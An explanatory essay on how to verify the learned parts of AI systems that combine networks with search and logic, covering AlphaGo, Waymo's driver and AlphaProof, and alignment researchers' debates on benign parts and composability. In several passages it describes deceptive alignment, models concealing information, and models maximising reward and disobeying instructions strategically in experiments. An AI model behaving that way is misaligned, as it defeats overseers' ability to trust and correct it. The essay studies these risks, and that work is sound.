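# Verifying the learned parts of AI systems that combine learning, search and logic

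## What are the learned parts of a composed system, and what do they do?

A composed system is an AI system that combines learned parts with search, planning or logic written by people. Programs that play Go, driverless cars and programs that prove theorems can all be built this way. A learned part is a component whose behaviour comes from training. It is usually a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Engineers can read the written code line by line but can't read a network that way, so anyone who relies on the system has to decide what evidence to require about each learned part and how much the written parts can make up for its shortcomings.

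Learning here means adjusting a component from examples or experience instead of programming it by hand. Search means trying many options, usually by following each some way ahead, and keeping the best. Planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Logic supplies rules for deriving statements from other statements. *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven AI* (Wang, Yang and Wu, 2022) contrasts inductive learning, which generalises from examples, with deductive reasoning, which works from existing knowledge. The difference matters for safety because a generalisation can fail on the next example, while the conclusion of a correct deduction is false only if one of its premises is false.

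### A Go program, a car and a prover

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can try every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, used two kinds of network to reduce the search. A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move, so the program can concentrate on the more probable ones. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to play every line to its end.

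DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from human games. It predicted the expert's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen. A second version started from the same weights and learned to win by playing against earlier copies of itself. It beat the first version in more than 80% of their games. DeepMind then trained a value network to predict the winner when the second version plays both sides.

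The written part is a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations by simulation. For every move *a* in a position *s* it stores an average value Q, a visit count N and a prior probability P from the policy network. Each simulation walks down the tree, always taking the move with the largest

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

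The bonus u favours moves with a high prior and shrinks as visits to the move increase. At the end of the walk, the value network scores the new position, and a fast, crude playout to the end of the game gives a second score. The program mixes the two scores, updates Q and N along the path, and starts again. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, merged the two networks into one in the successor program, AlphaZero. Its network maps a position to a pair (**p**, v), move probabilities and a value. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes the probabilities as weights given at a "first glance" of the board. Training pulls v towards the final result z and pulls **p** towards π, the distribution of moves that the search itself arrived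 at, by minimising

(z − v)² − πᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for the weights and the last term keeps them small. The search thus teaches the network that guides it.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is the company's own account of its driverless taxis. One network fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers without a fixed human meaning. A second network, a vision-language model, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer then checks the trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer tests them against physical limits and traffic laws and is itself "AI-based".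 A single component, including the one that does the checking, can therefore contain both learned and written parts.

The third example, AlphaProof, writes mathematical proofs. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it, and *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and works in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Engineers can use the same arrangement for planning, with a language model writing the plan and a checker testing it against a written description of the permitted actions and the goal.

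### Five jobs, and what a mistake does in each

A proposer suggests moves, plans, proofs or code for something else to test. AlphaGo's policy network does this inside the search, despite its name, and so does AlphaProof's language model. A bad suggestion mostly wastes time, because the test rejects it. Missing a good option is worse, because the test covers only what is proposed. A low prior in AlphaGo can have nearly the same effect, because the search gives each move a bonus proportional to its prior divided by one plus its number of visits, N. If two moves look equally good apart from their priors of 0.5 and 0.001, and the search has not yet tried the less likely one, the other move's bonus falls to the same level only after 499 visits, when 0.5 / (1 + N) = 0.001. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a champion program with a handcrafted evaluation,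 examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues credit the network with focusing the search on promising lines, which also means that the result depends much more on which lines the network chooses.

An evaluator, such as a value function, search heuristic or reward model (a network that rates outputs, often to train another network), scores options. An evaluator's mistake changes the ranking, and a search for the highest score will tend to find options whose scores are too high. Attacks on Go programs exploit this weakness. Combining the evaluator with a second estimate helps. AlphaGo played best when it gave equal weight to the value network and the playouts, winning at least 95% of its games against the other variants.

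Waymo's Critic is another kind of evaluator. It reviews driving in simulation and in road logs, and its assessments are used in the next round of training. If it rates poor driving as good, later versions of the driver can learn to repeat it. Waymo argues that without a good Critic its driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo said in 2025 that the driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from a single foundation model, so an error in that model could appear in both the driver and the Critic.

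A perceiver turns images, sensor data or text into the symbols that the rest of the system uses. Later parts of the system can't easily catch its mistakes, because a planner that receives only the symbols can plan flawlessly around an object that is not there. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to Streetsblog (2019), the software kept changing its classification of the woman between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the NTSB linked those changes to the system's failure to predict her path. The NTSB also found that the system's designers had made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, and Fortune (2019) reported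 that the safety driver was watching a video at the time.

A world model predicts what follows from an action, and people may write it or a network may learn it. AlphaZero's is written, and it is exact because the rules of chess fix what each move does to the board. Traffic has no such rules, and the Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) introduced for simulation, is a learned generator of realistic driving scenes. When a world model is wrong, a plan can succeed in the model and fail outside it. Waymo describes a crude example in which engineers replay recorded traffic. The other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, so the prediction is wrong for every manoeuvre that real drivers would react to, for example by braking or yielding.

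A policy maps the current state to an action. With no search or checker after it, the system acts on each of its mistakes. AlphaGo's second policy network can also be used this way. Without search, it won 85% of games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Whether such a network is a policy or a proposer therefore depends on what the engineers put after it, and verifying the same weights can require very different evidence in each role.

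Designers of self-driving cars face a similar choice. A pure end-to-end system is a single policy that turns raw pixels into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned of competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems and said that even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo sells the rival design, so it is hardly neutral. Still, a network that goes directly from pixels to steering gives a checker no list of objects or planned path to inspect.

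### Alignment, interpretability and predictability

People may judge whether a learned part is good enough by any of three standards. Alignment is about what the part optimises for and whether its users would want that. Interpretability is about whether people can tell why the part produces its outputs. Predictability is about whether people can foresee how it will behave on new inputs, and how confidently.

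AlphaGo's value network shows that a learned part can become more predictable while remaining opaque. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network memorised results, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. The network was trained to predict the winner both times, so if the training target settles what it is optimising for, its alignment did not change. It became much more predictable, because its performance in training was now a fair guide to its average performance on new positions of the same sort. It was still opaque, however. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that AlphaGo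 cannot explain why a particular move is promising.

The network's average error gives little assurance about any single position, especially one that an opponent has picked to cause trouble. Its training target also doesn't establish what it computes, because a network can learn to compute something else that scores well on the same data.

The best training goal for a learned part can depend on the part's job, and it is not always the goal closest to the system's own. AlphaGo had two policy networks, one trained to imitate human players and the other trained to win, and the imitator worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because human players spread their choices over several promising moves, whereas training to win concentrates on the single best one. The value network, which evaluates positions, served the program better when it learned from games played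 by the network trained to win, which was the stronger player. These comparisons measured playing strength, which is very different from safety.

### Specification, verification and testing

A specification is a precise statement of what a part or a system must do. Chiatti and colleagues give typical examples, such as that the system must never enter an unsafe state or that it must reach a desired state within a given time. Testing means running the part on a sample of inputs and counting the failures. Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that the specification holds for every input it covers.

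A small network might take a car's speed and its distance to an obstacle as inputs and return a braking force. Its specification might require at least half of the full braking force whenever the distance is under ten metres and the speed is over five metres per second. Testing a million points in that region would leave infinitely many untested, whereas verification has to cover every point in it.

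A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. A sound verifier may still fail to prove a property that holds, so a proof is strong evidence that the property holds, but a failure to prove it is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A proof also covers only the property as written. If the engineer wrote a property for pedestrians up to ten metres away when it should have been twenty, the proof does not cover a pedestrian at fifteen.

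In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet separate measured claims from formal ones and treat every guarantee as limited to a stated property under stated assumptions. Chiatti and colleagues note that guarantees for neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

Companies use the word "proven" more loosely. Waymo describes its goal as safety that is "proven, not just promised", and cites more than 100 million driverless miles and a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This testing is good evidence about the average mile, but it is not verification. Neither of Waymo's two accounts proves that the validation layer rejects every dangerous trajectory. In AlphaProof, by contrast, Lean checks each finished proof in full.

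### Neuro-symbolic AI

Researchers call the combination of neural networks with explicit symbols and rules neuro-symbolic AI, and they disagree about what belongs under the name. For Wang and colleagues it is any hybrid that couples neural and symbolic methods, loosely or tightly. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, complain that the field has no generally accepted formal definition. They start from a stricter reading by Artur Garcez and Luis Lamb, who require a principled integration of neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning, and they turn it into a formula:

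F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) b(φ, ω) dm(ω).

Here φ is a logical sentence and ω is one way of assigning values to its symbols. The logic function l picks out the assignments that satisfy the sentence, b is the weight that the network gives to each assignment, and the measure m reduces the integral to a sum when there are finitely many assignments. In the paper's example, a network takes a camera image from a mathematics department and gives probabilities for "happy", "coffee" and "publication". The sentence states that happiness requires coffee or a publication, so it is false only when "happy" is true and the other two are false. If the network gave probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the three were independent, the sentence would hold with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.8.

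De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 existing systems to this formula, and AlphaGo is not among them. Mättas and colleagues do count AlphaGo as neuro-symbolic, under a pattern from the computer scientist Henry Kautz in which a mainly symbolic program calls a neural subroutine. They require symbols with defined meanings to take a direct part in learning or inference, which excludes a language model that only calls a tool or looks up documents. Chiatti and colleagues include tool-using language models, along with AlphaGo and AlphaProof. A claim about what neuro-symbolic systems can guarantee may therefore be true under one definition and false under another. The term "composed system" is broader and also covers a language model that uses a calculator for arithmetic.

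## Must a learned part be aligned, or only well understood and well behaved?

Jessica Taylor's post *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* (2017) started an online argument over what designers should demand of machine learning inside a larger system. Taylor had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which looks for mathematical foundations for safe AI. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied in the comments. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had followed Christiano's proposals closely, questioned his replies.

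Taylor's post is a critique of ALBA, Christiano's scheme for aligned learning. In ALBA, a human expert's judgements supply a reward function for training an agent that is weaker than the expert but much faster. The expert then works with many copies of that agent, and this more capable team oversees the training of the next agent. If no round introduces an aim the users would object to, the process can in principle continue until the agents match the best that ordinary training produces.

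Christiano acknowledged that a small chance of failure in each round could add up. If each round had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 20 rounds would be about 18%. There is also little evidence that the method works. OpenAI tried iterated amplification, a later form of the idea, on five toy tasks such as finding the shortest path between two points, with an algorithm in place of the human judge.

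### What ALBA leaves out

Taylor objected that ALBA aligns only systems that work by learning, and so does not cover search or logic. Feedback can explain how a network comes to recognise objects, because people can tell it when it is wrong. People can also grade philosophical work, but the grader needs a way of judging it that did not come from grades. Taylor listed three kinds of system that people might expect to be powerful without being able to explain that power as learning: one organised like a human brain, one that emerges from natural selection in a single large world, and one that follows a theory of reasoning that people have worked out. If a careless developer built any of these, a careful developer who had only ALBA could not build a safe equivalent.

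Christiano agreed that learning isn't the only driver of AI, but he gave three reasons for working on it first. It was already the dominant component of powerful systems, it posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques, and when he tried to analyse evolution, brain-like designs or explicit reasoning, he got stuck on the learning in them. The first reason has held up. The second matters most for composed systems, but Christiano hardly argued for it. When Dai asked him why he believed it, he answered only Dai's other questions. The third describes one researcher's experience, but if it holds generally, a designer who replaces learning with evolution or a brain-like design will face the same problem.

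### Dai's question

Dai asked whether a learned part has to be aligned, or whether it is enough for it to behave well and be well understood if people then build it into a larger aligned design alongside search and logic. Christiano replied that the part should be benign, corrigible or something similar, and that designers would need this whether the part acts directly or is part of a larger system. He calls a system benign if it does not optimise for anything its users would object to. A corrigible system lets people correct it and helps them stay in control.

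A benign part can still be unsafe, as when a perceiver fails to recognise a pedestrian. Christiano has compared a benign system to a window, which isn't trying to harm anyone but won't protect people from what comes through it. Requiring a part to be benign also adds very little when the part is simple, because nobody has reason to think that a small network that turns speed and distance into a braking force pursues any goal. The requirement matters much more for a model that can plan.

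Christiano gave the best support for the claim that a designer needs benign parts in either case a year later, in his replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). Misalignment, he wrote there, results from specific optimisation pressures. Putting a trained network inside a larger program does not undo the pressures that shaped it. But the program can limit what the network can affect, which Christiano's answer to Dai leaves out. If a theorem prover accepts only proofs that a checker has verified, a malign network that proposes proofs can do far less than one with access to a bank account.

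Christiano said he wanted "safe and safely composable versions of each important AI ingredient". He thought designers could add search and planning to ALBA in a straightforward way, and that the main obstacle was security amplification, which means making it harder for an attacker to find inputs that cause a failure. He had less to offer on logic because he could not say what a useful technique would look like. Dai asked him to write up the straightforward way, but the exchange ends with that request, so composability was still a hope in 2017. Christiano and Yudkowsky both accept that a system of aligned parts can still be misaligned as a whole.

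### The toaster, the textbook and the microprocessor

Earlier in the thread, Dai had described two ways people might come to trust a reasoning process. With white-box understanding, they can define good reasoning formally, explain why the definition is right and show why a given algorithm approximates it. With black-box understanding, they define good reasoning by its results, as whatever a group of people would conclude in an ideally safe and supportive setting, and then show that the process produces nearly the same range of conclusions. Dai argued that an opaque part, such as a network that imitates human behaviour, rules out white-box understanding, and he could not see how anyone would gather enough evidence for black-box understanding in the time available.

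Christiano rejected the choice. He said an aligned AI only has to be competent and help people stay in control while they do their own reflecting, and that people can test for competence. He then asked Dai to imagine someone who reasons correctly but also uses a toaster. An ordinary engineer, less capable than the user in every respect, built the toaster while the user watched for tricks. The user has checked that it makes toast but has no mathematical or philosophical understanding of how the engineer arrived at the design. Christiano asked whether the user therefore has no rational grounds for using it. He asked the same about a relativity textbook, and complained that Dai's argument had not yet relied on any property of the opaque object.

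The complaint was fair, and the toaster refutes the claim that people need a theory of a thing before they can reasonably use it. But Christiano's confidence in the toaster rests on three conditions that a large network often doesn't meet: the maker is less capable than the user, the user watched the design, and the toaster has one simple job that the user can check completely. A network may outperform the people who oversee it, and watching a training run does not reveal what the weights will compute. A toaster also has little influence on its owner's reasoning, while a textbook changes what the reader believes.

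Dai replied that he called a complex object "opaque" if nobody designed it to be easy to reason about, so that people find it very hard to tell whether it has the properties that make it safe to use. A typical microprocessor is opaque because it may contain flaws and backdoors that are hard to detect, while one designed to be provably correct is transparent.

On this definition, an object can be opaque with respect to one property and transparent with respect to another. If the last step of a network limits its output to between 0 and 1, anyone can see that it will never return 7, even if nobody can say why it returned 0.3. Nearly everyone relies on opaque microprocessors, so opacity alone does not make a thing unacceptable. People need evidence about the property that matters, and more of it when more is at stake.

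Dai accepted that people have such evidence about toasters and textbooks. Human thinking varies so much that a toaster makes no real difference to the range of conclusions people reach. A reader with enough time could have worked out relativity alone, and long experience shows that a human-written textbook rarely misleads anyone so badly that they can't recover. He doubted that this kind of evidence would be enough once superintelligent AIs exist. A textbook might contain subtle mistakes that make its readers reason badly about certain questions. Nobody can exploit those mistakes today, but a powerful adversary might be able to.

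This is the strongest step in Dai's argument, because it replaces the average case with the worst case. Suppose a part gives a harmful answer to one question in a million. Someone who asks 1,000 ordinary questions has about a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer. An adversary who knows which question triggers it can get it every time. The argument requires an adversary who can find the error and steer the system towards it, so it is much weaker for a part that nobody outside can influence. Yudkowsky's work on optimisation pressure suggests that a search inside the system can exploit errors in a similar way.

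However, Dai's point about adversaries does not show that the learned part has to be benign. An adversary can exploit a subtle error in a benign part as easily as in any other, as Christiano's own comparison with a window implies. If anything, Dai's point favours understanding the part well enough to find its errors, or proving that the errors stay within limits.

Christiano's preferred way of making agents more capable relied on imitating what people do over short periods and discarding any changes in their minds that they couldn't write down. Dai also worried that those changes might matter a great deal over years of reasoning. If so, good behaviour in short tests could be poor evidence of behaviour over the long run, even without an adversary.

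### Alignment in the design of the whole

Christiano offered what he called a caricature of MIRI's view, that learning leads to doom and so people need a different approach. A better case for a different approach is that if people know why every step of a system's reasoning is correct, they don't have to extrapolate from tests, and an adversary has fewer hidden errors to find. Taylor added that Christiano's case for ALBA consisted of plausibility arguments, which she argued are hard to build on because they rarely come with a model strong enough to prove anything.

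Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that AlphaGo's alignment comes from its written part, because people understand Monte Carlo tree search and it ends in a precise formal measure of winning. He contrasted this with an imaginary recurrent network, a network that feeds its own state back into itself, whose Go moves improve somewhat the longer it runs. Engineers might train a second network to jump straight to the state that the original reaches after 100 steps, run the original for another 200 steps from there, and repeat. The result may not be aimed at winning, even if the original was, because the original may stop improving at some point and nothing outside the networks measures whether the later versions play better or worse.

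Christiano replied that the hardest problems in his approach would also affect MIRI's. He thought research on foundations could avoid them only if developers gave up large-scale machine learning altogether, which he called "a very serious handicap". Large language models, whose reasoning is learned rather than written by hand, have since become the strongest general systems, so he seems to have been right about the handicap. MIRI could still be right about the safety of systems whose reasoning nobody understands.

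A designer can also keep the learned parts and look for alignment in how the system combines them. Koen Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, uses "cognitive architecture" to mean the connected building blocks inside anything that perceives, processes its perceptions and acts, including companies and governments. He would prefer that the people a system affects decide what "aligned" means through informed debate. On that view, nobody can establish alignment by inspecting one network.

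Holtman's main example is an AI system with the equivalent of a company's compliance officer. The system first lists every action it could take, such as each advertisement it might show a user. An expert system, which applies rules that people wrote by hand, then removes the illegal actions, such as showing gambling advertisements to minors. A profit predictor estimates the profit from each remaining action, and the system takes the most profitable one. The predictor considers only profit, but the whole system still obeys the law as its programmers encoded it. Holtman reports that companies routinely deploy architectures like this. He favours old techniques such as expert systems partly because auditors can inspect them.

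The design requires less of the profit predictor but more of the perceiver, because the filter relies on the context it receives. If a network estimates users' ages and classifies a fifteen-year-old as an adult, the expert system will apply its rule correctly and still let the gambling advertisement through. Holtman also grants that the filter can be only as good as the applicable laws.

Holtman's second proposal is to make the AI's world model wrong on purpose. Suppose a company's AI can provide a service that costs $50, or withhold it and risk a $1,000 fine if the customer complains successfully. An AI that maximises profit will provide the service only to customers who are more than 5% likely to do so. If the designers multiply the fine by 100 in the AI's calculations, the threshold falls to 0.05%, but customers below it still lose out. Holtman suggests removing the regulator from the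 world model, so that the AI no longer weighs the fine against the cost of the service. The AI would then treat all customers alike, but it would withhold the service from all of them, because its model would predict a $50 saving and no fine. The designers would therefore need another rule that requires the AI to provide the service.

### Four candidate standards

These arguments suggest four standards a designer might set for a learned part: it is benign, people understand it, its behaviour is bounded, or something else checks its output.

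The best reason to require a benign part is that people can't anticipate everything. A test, a proof or an explanation covers only what somebody thought to ask about. A highly capable part might find harmful actions that nobody had listed, and a benign part would not search for them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the relevant range of failures, from ordinary errors such as hallucinations, through models that exploit loopholes or conceal information, to a model with a lasting objective that conflicts with human interests. Ordinary errors don't depend on whether anyone is watching, but a model that conceals information can fail exactly where people aren't looking. However, nobody has a direct test for whether a part is benign. Christiano admitted to Dai that the absence of bad optimisation is hard to formalise or achieve,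 although he thought it looked easier than showing that a process reasons correctly.

Understanding is most valuable when good behaviour might be misleading. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after this exchange, looks for what it calls mechanistic explanations of networks. According to an account of ARC's research, these explanations must never rely on the input-output behaviour of a model or even its components. For instance, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the researcher cannot assume that they are correlated in general. The account presents this rule as useful against deceptive models, which could behave well in every test. It is much stricter than watching an engineer build a toaster. Unlike the other standards, though, understanding does not make a part safe, since people might understand a part completely and discover that it is malign.

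A bound on behaviour is the most direct answer to Dai's adversary, because a proof that the braking network meets its specification also holds for the inputs an attacker would choose. Engineers don't need to know how the network computes the force or what its training rewarded. But somebody must be able to write the property as a formula. That is easy for "at least half of full force", but nobody has a comparable formula for good advice. A bound also doesn't determine what the part does within it, which still depends on training.

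Checking the output requires the least of the learned part itself. AlphaProof's language model can suggest any number of bad proofs, and Lean will reject them. Dai accepted that an AI could use an opaque solver for logical formulas for certain purposes, because the AI could verify the answers. Christiano, however, doubted that answers from an arbitrarily powerful adversary would be safe for any purpose. In 2026 Anthropic argued similarly to Dai that automating research on alignment failures is comparatively safe when an objective benchmark measures the results. When fallible people have to judge the work, an automated researcher's mistakes can go unnoticed.

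Yudkowsky identified the main weakness of checking, which he calls the X-and-only-X problem. If people ask for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, they can run it and confirm that it does. It is much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Christiano hoped to address this by giving a more capable overseer access to the part's workings and by looking for the situations in which the part is most likely to fail. Both steps require some understanding of the part as well as checks on its output.

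### When the language model does the searching

The 2017 discussion treated learning as one ingredient, to which people might add search and logic. Language models of 2025 and 2026 do much of the searching and reasoning themselves. Before answering, they generate text that tries an approach, identifies a problem and tries something else. In 2017 Christiano thought that an AI made entirely of learning was the most likely possibility, though not a particularly likely one. Current systems are much closer to that than to a design in which hand-written search and logic surround a modest learned part.

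This reduces the gap that Taylor saw in ALBA, because a method for aligning learned behaviour would now also apply to a good deal of search and reasoning. Her point about feedback still holds, since training can reward an answer that people judge to be good without showing that the reasoning behind it was sound. Dai's alternative, a well-behaved learned part inside a larger aligned design, has become harder to apply, because little of the larger design is left if one model proposes the plan, evaluates it and decides when to stop.

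Developers may return to building systems from separate learned parts. Steven Byrnes's *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025) quotes David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They write that human feedback side-stepped the need for learned value functions, and that reasoning in human terms lessened the need for world models. They suspect that the field gave up something valuable as a result. If developers act on this view, value functions and world models will again be separate components that somebody has to assess.

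Alignment researchers disagree about whether that would be good news. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano wrote that if powerful AI looked like AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, that might get people much of the way to alignment. He said researchers could put a candidate solution directly into its architecture and see whether it worked. A commenter objected that the step in which the network learns from the search is not safe in itself. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes argues that nobody should build human-level AI from reinforcement learning and search without a much better plan for making it friendly. He attributes much of the danger to the reward function. AlphaGo Zero's programmers could define its reward exactly, as winning at Go, but no one has an exact definition of what people want from a general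 assistant.

There is also more evidence now about how learned parts go wrong than in 2017, when the participants discussed malign optimisation mostly as a future possibility. CSIS places today's worst cases in the middle of its range, short of the lasting malign objectives at the far end. In these cases, models in experiments learn to maximise a reward signal and sometimes disobey instructions in ways that look strategic. The toaster is therefore a poor comparison for these models, because it can't conceal information from its owner.

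A language model could now read the law and act as the compliance officer in Holtman's architecture, which would save programmers from translating statutes into rules by hand. But the filter would then be a learned part too, and auditors would lose the readable rules that made it attractive. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) discusses an approach called open agency, in which engineers build more transparent agents out of components that remain black boxes. For example, several models might pass written plans to one another, so that people could read each plan and catch a bad step before anything acted on it, provided that the plan describes what the models go on to do.

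## Do good properties of the parts carry over to the whole?

A system can be unsafe even if every learned part meets the right standard. This can happen when the property required of the parts does not compose. A property composes if the whole must have it whenever every part does. For example, a machine made entirely of steel parts is steel, but a machine made of light parts can still be heavy.

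### Transistors, tools and trained networks

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that interpretability, alignment and corrigibility are like lightness, in that a whole can lack them even if all its parts have them. His main example starts with the transistor, an electronic switch. Wentworth knows how transistors work and how to wire them into a processor and memory. He can also write code for that processor, write a compiler for a language such as Python, and use Python to train a neural network. He therefore understands all the network's low-level pieces and how they connect, but he doesn't understand what happens inside the network after training.

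He makes the same argument about tools. A transistor doesn't plan, deceive anyone or try to preserve itself. But if people can build an AI agent on a computer, they can build it from transistors, so a collection of tools can be an agent. Inspecting the pieces one at a time would not reveal this, because a single logic gate (a small circuit of a few transistors) does nothing suspicious even when the computer is running a malicious program.

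Limits on behaviour can disappear in the same way when parts are combined. A single scientist uses a modest budget and changes little of the world, but science as a whole has no such limits.

In a pocket calculator, a transistor belongs to a circuit that an engineer designed to add numbers. Understanding the transistor helps people understand the calculator if they also have the engineer's explanation of the circuit, so the transistor example doesn't show that people can never understand a large system through its parts. In a trained network, however, nobody decided what any group of neurons should do. *Search versus design* argues that this difference matters for trust. When people design something, they alternate between building it and reorganising it into subsystems, each with a helpful story about what it does. Machine learning and evolution search for something that works, and what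 they find is harder to understand.

### When the parts are agents

Wentworth allows one exception, for aligned agents that are capable enough to model the whole system and coordinate with each other. Each can work out which of its own actions will make the system behave well, and will choose them because it is aligned. Suppose one AI agent heats a building whenever it is below 21°C and another cools it whenever it is above 19°C. Both are trying to keep the occupants comfortable, but at 20°C they work against each other and waste energy. If each knew about the other, they could agree to do nothing between 19°C and 21°C.

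The exception doesn't cover agents that see only their own small task. One example is HCH, a thought experiment by Christiano in which a person answers a question by delegating parts of it to copies of themselves, who can delegate in turn. Wentworth objects that people can't model a large organisation as a whole, because too much depends on specialist skills and local knowledge that managers' spreadsheets leave out. The organisation might not be aligned even if every member is.

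Dai, who had questioned Christiano in 2017, doubted that we can learn much about HCH from the failings of ordinary organisations. He said that economic theories attribute most inefficiencies in firms and markets to people having different interests, whereas copies of one person would share the same interests. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at startups of about 20 people who largely shared a goal. He also described how a bad idea might spread through HCH without any ill will. Someone far down the tree ignores the assigned question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, others pass it up, whether or not it is true. With ten helpers per person, the sixth level down has a million people, so if one in 10,000 of them sent such a message, 100 messages would start up the tree. Wentworth's experience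 at startups is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because it requires only that honest people sometimes mistake a persuasive message for a true one. Dai, himself sceptical of HCH, still wanted to know why shared values and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough.

Wentworth thinks that dividing a system or task into smaller pieces makes the problem worse. Some interpretability researchers talk of hiring ten thousand people to interpret one small circuit each. Others would divide a task into pieces simple enough for a weak AI that people can oversee. Smaller pieces are easier to check, but more of what matters then lies in how they interact. The number of possible pairs grows from 45 with ten parts to almost 50 million with 10,000.

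### Huge systems that people already understand

One commenter answered that supporters of dividing up tasks would accept that understandable pieces don't always make an understandable system, but claim that people can choose to combine the pieces in an understandable way. The commenter's examples were chip factories, military operations and the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system, with tens of millions of lines of code). The commenter agreed with Wentworth that carrying properties over to the whole is the central problem, but called it engineering more than research, and worried more that equally powerful systems that nobody understands may be much easier to build. Another reader doubted that people understand even the existing examples well enough to give solid guarantees. Programmers still regularly find security flaws in the Linux kernel, so people can understand a system in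 this sense and still miss many of its flaws.

Another reply was that the number of parts and the quality of their interfaces matter. A few aligned parts with clean interfaces would probably be safe together, and even a large network of them might avoid anything as extreme as a secret plot against people. Wentworth agreed that this described his view, but he called natural language, the interface that optimists about HCH depend on, obviously leaky.

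Wentworth's *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* explains why good interfaces to complex systems are rare and expensive. It retells a story by Don Norman, a writer on design, about a refrigerator with one control for the freezer and another for fresh food. The refrigerator had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control adjusted the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each control changed both temperatures. Language can mislead people in a similar way. Wentworth once overheard a designer ask an engineer to put something at the top of a web page without moving anything else. They argued for about 30 minutes because the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down.

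Both sides therefore accept that good properties sometimes carry over and sometimes don't. They disagree about whether people already know how to make them carry over at the scale of advanced AI, and about what developers would have to give up to do it. People understand laptops largely because engineers developed the components over many years and knew what each was for. Developers could build AI in the same way, by training and studying one small module at a time, but it would probably perform a good deal worse than a system trained all together. If they train everything together, they don't know in advance what each part does. A composed system is somewhere in between, because people chose what passes between a network and the written code, such as a distance in metres, but training determined what the signals between the network's neurons mean.

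### Pieces that cannot conspire

ARC faces the problem inside a single network. A 2026 account of its research, whose author speaks only for himself, describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire against people. His main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing another goal. A network of neurons might be deceptive even though no single neuron can be, because the deception would lie in how the neurons interact. So each piece must be harmless on its own and unable to coordinate with the others towards a bad outcome.

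The account requires the pieces to be simple and independent so that researchers can calculate with it. A neuron is simple because its output is a simple function of the activations before it, but it isn't independent, because its output on one input is correlated with its output on other inputs and with other neurons' outputs. Many of ARC's methods therefore instead use the terms of a calculation that estimates a network's behaviour from its weights. These terms should be "subjectively" uncorrelated, meaning that a clever gambler with limited computing power would not change their best guess about the others after learning the value of one term.

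The account illustrates this with a function λ(i), which is +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 of them and the values add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04, assuming the other numbers resemble these. The account's method starts from an estimate of 0, because about half the values should be positive, and uses each checked value only for its own number, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

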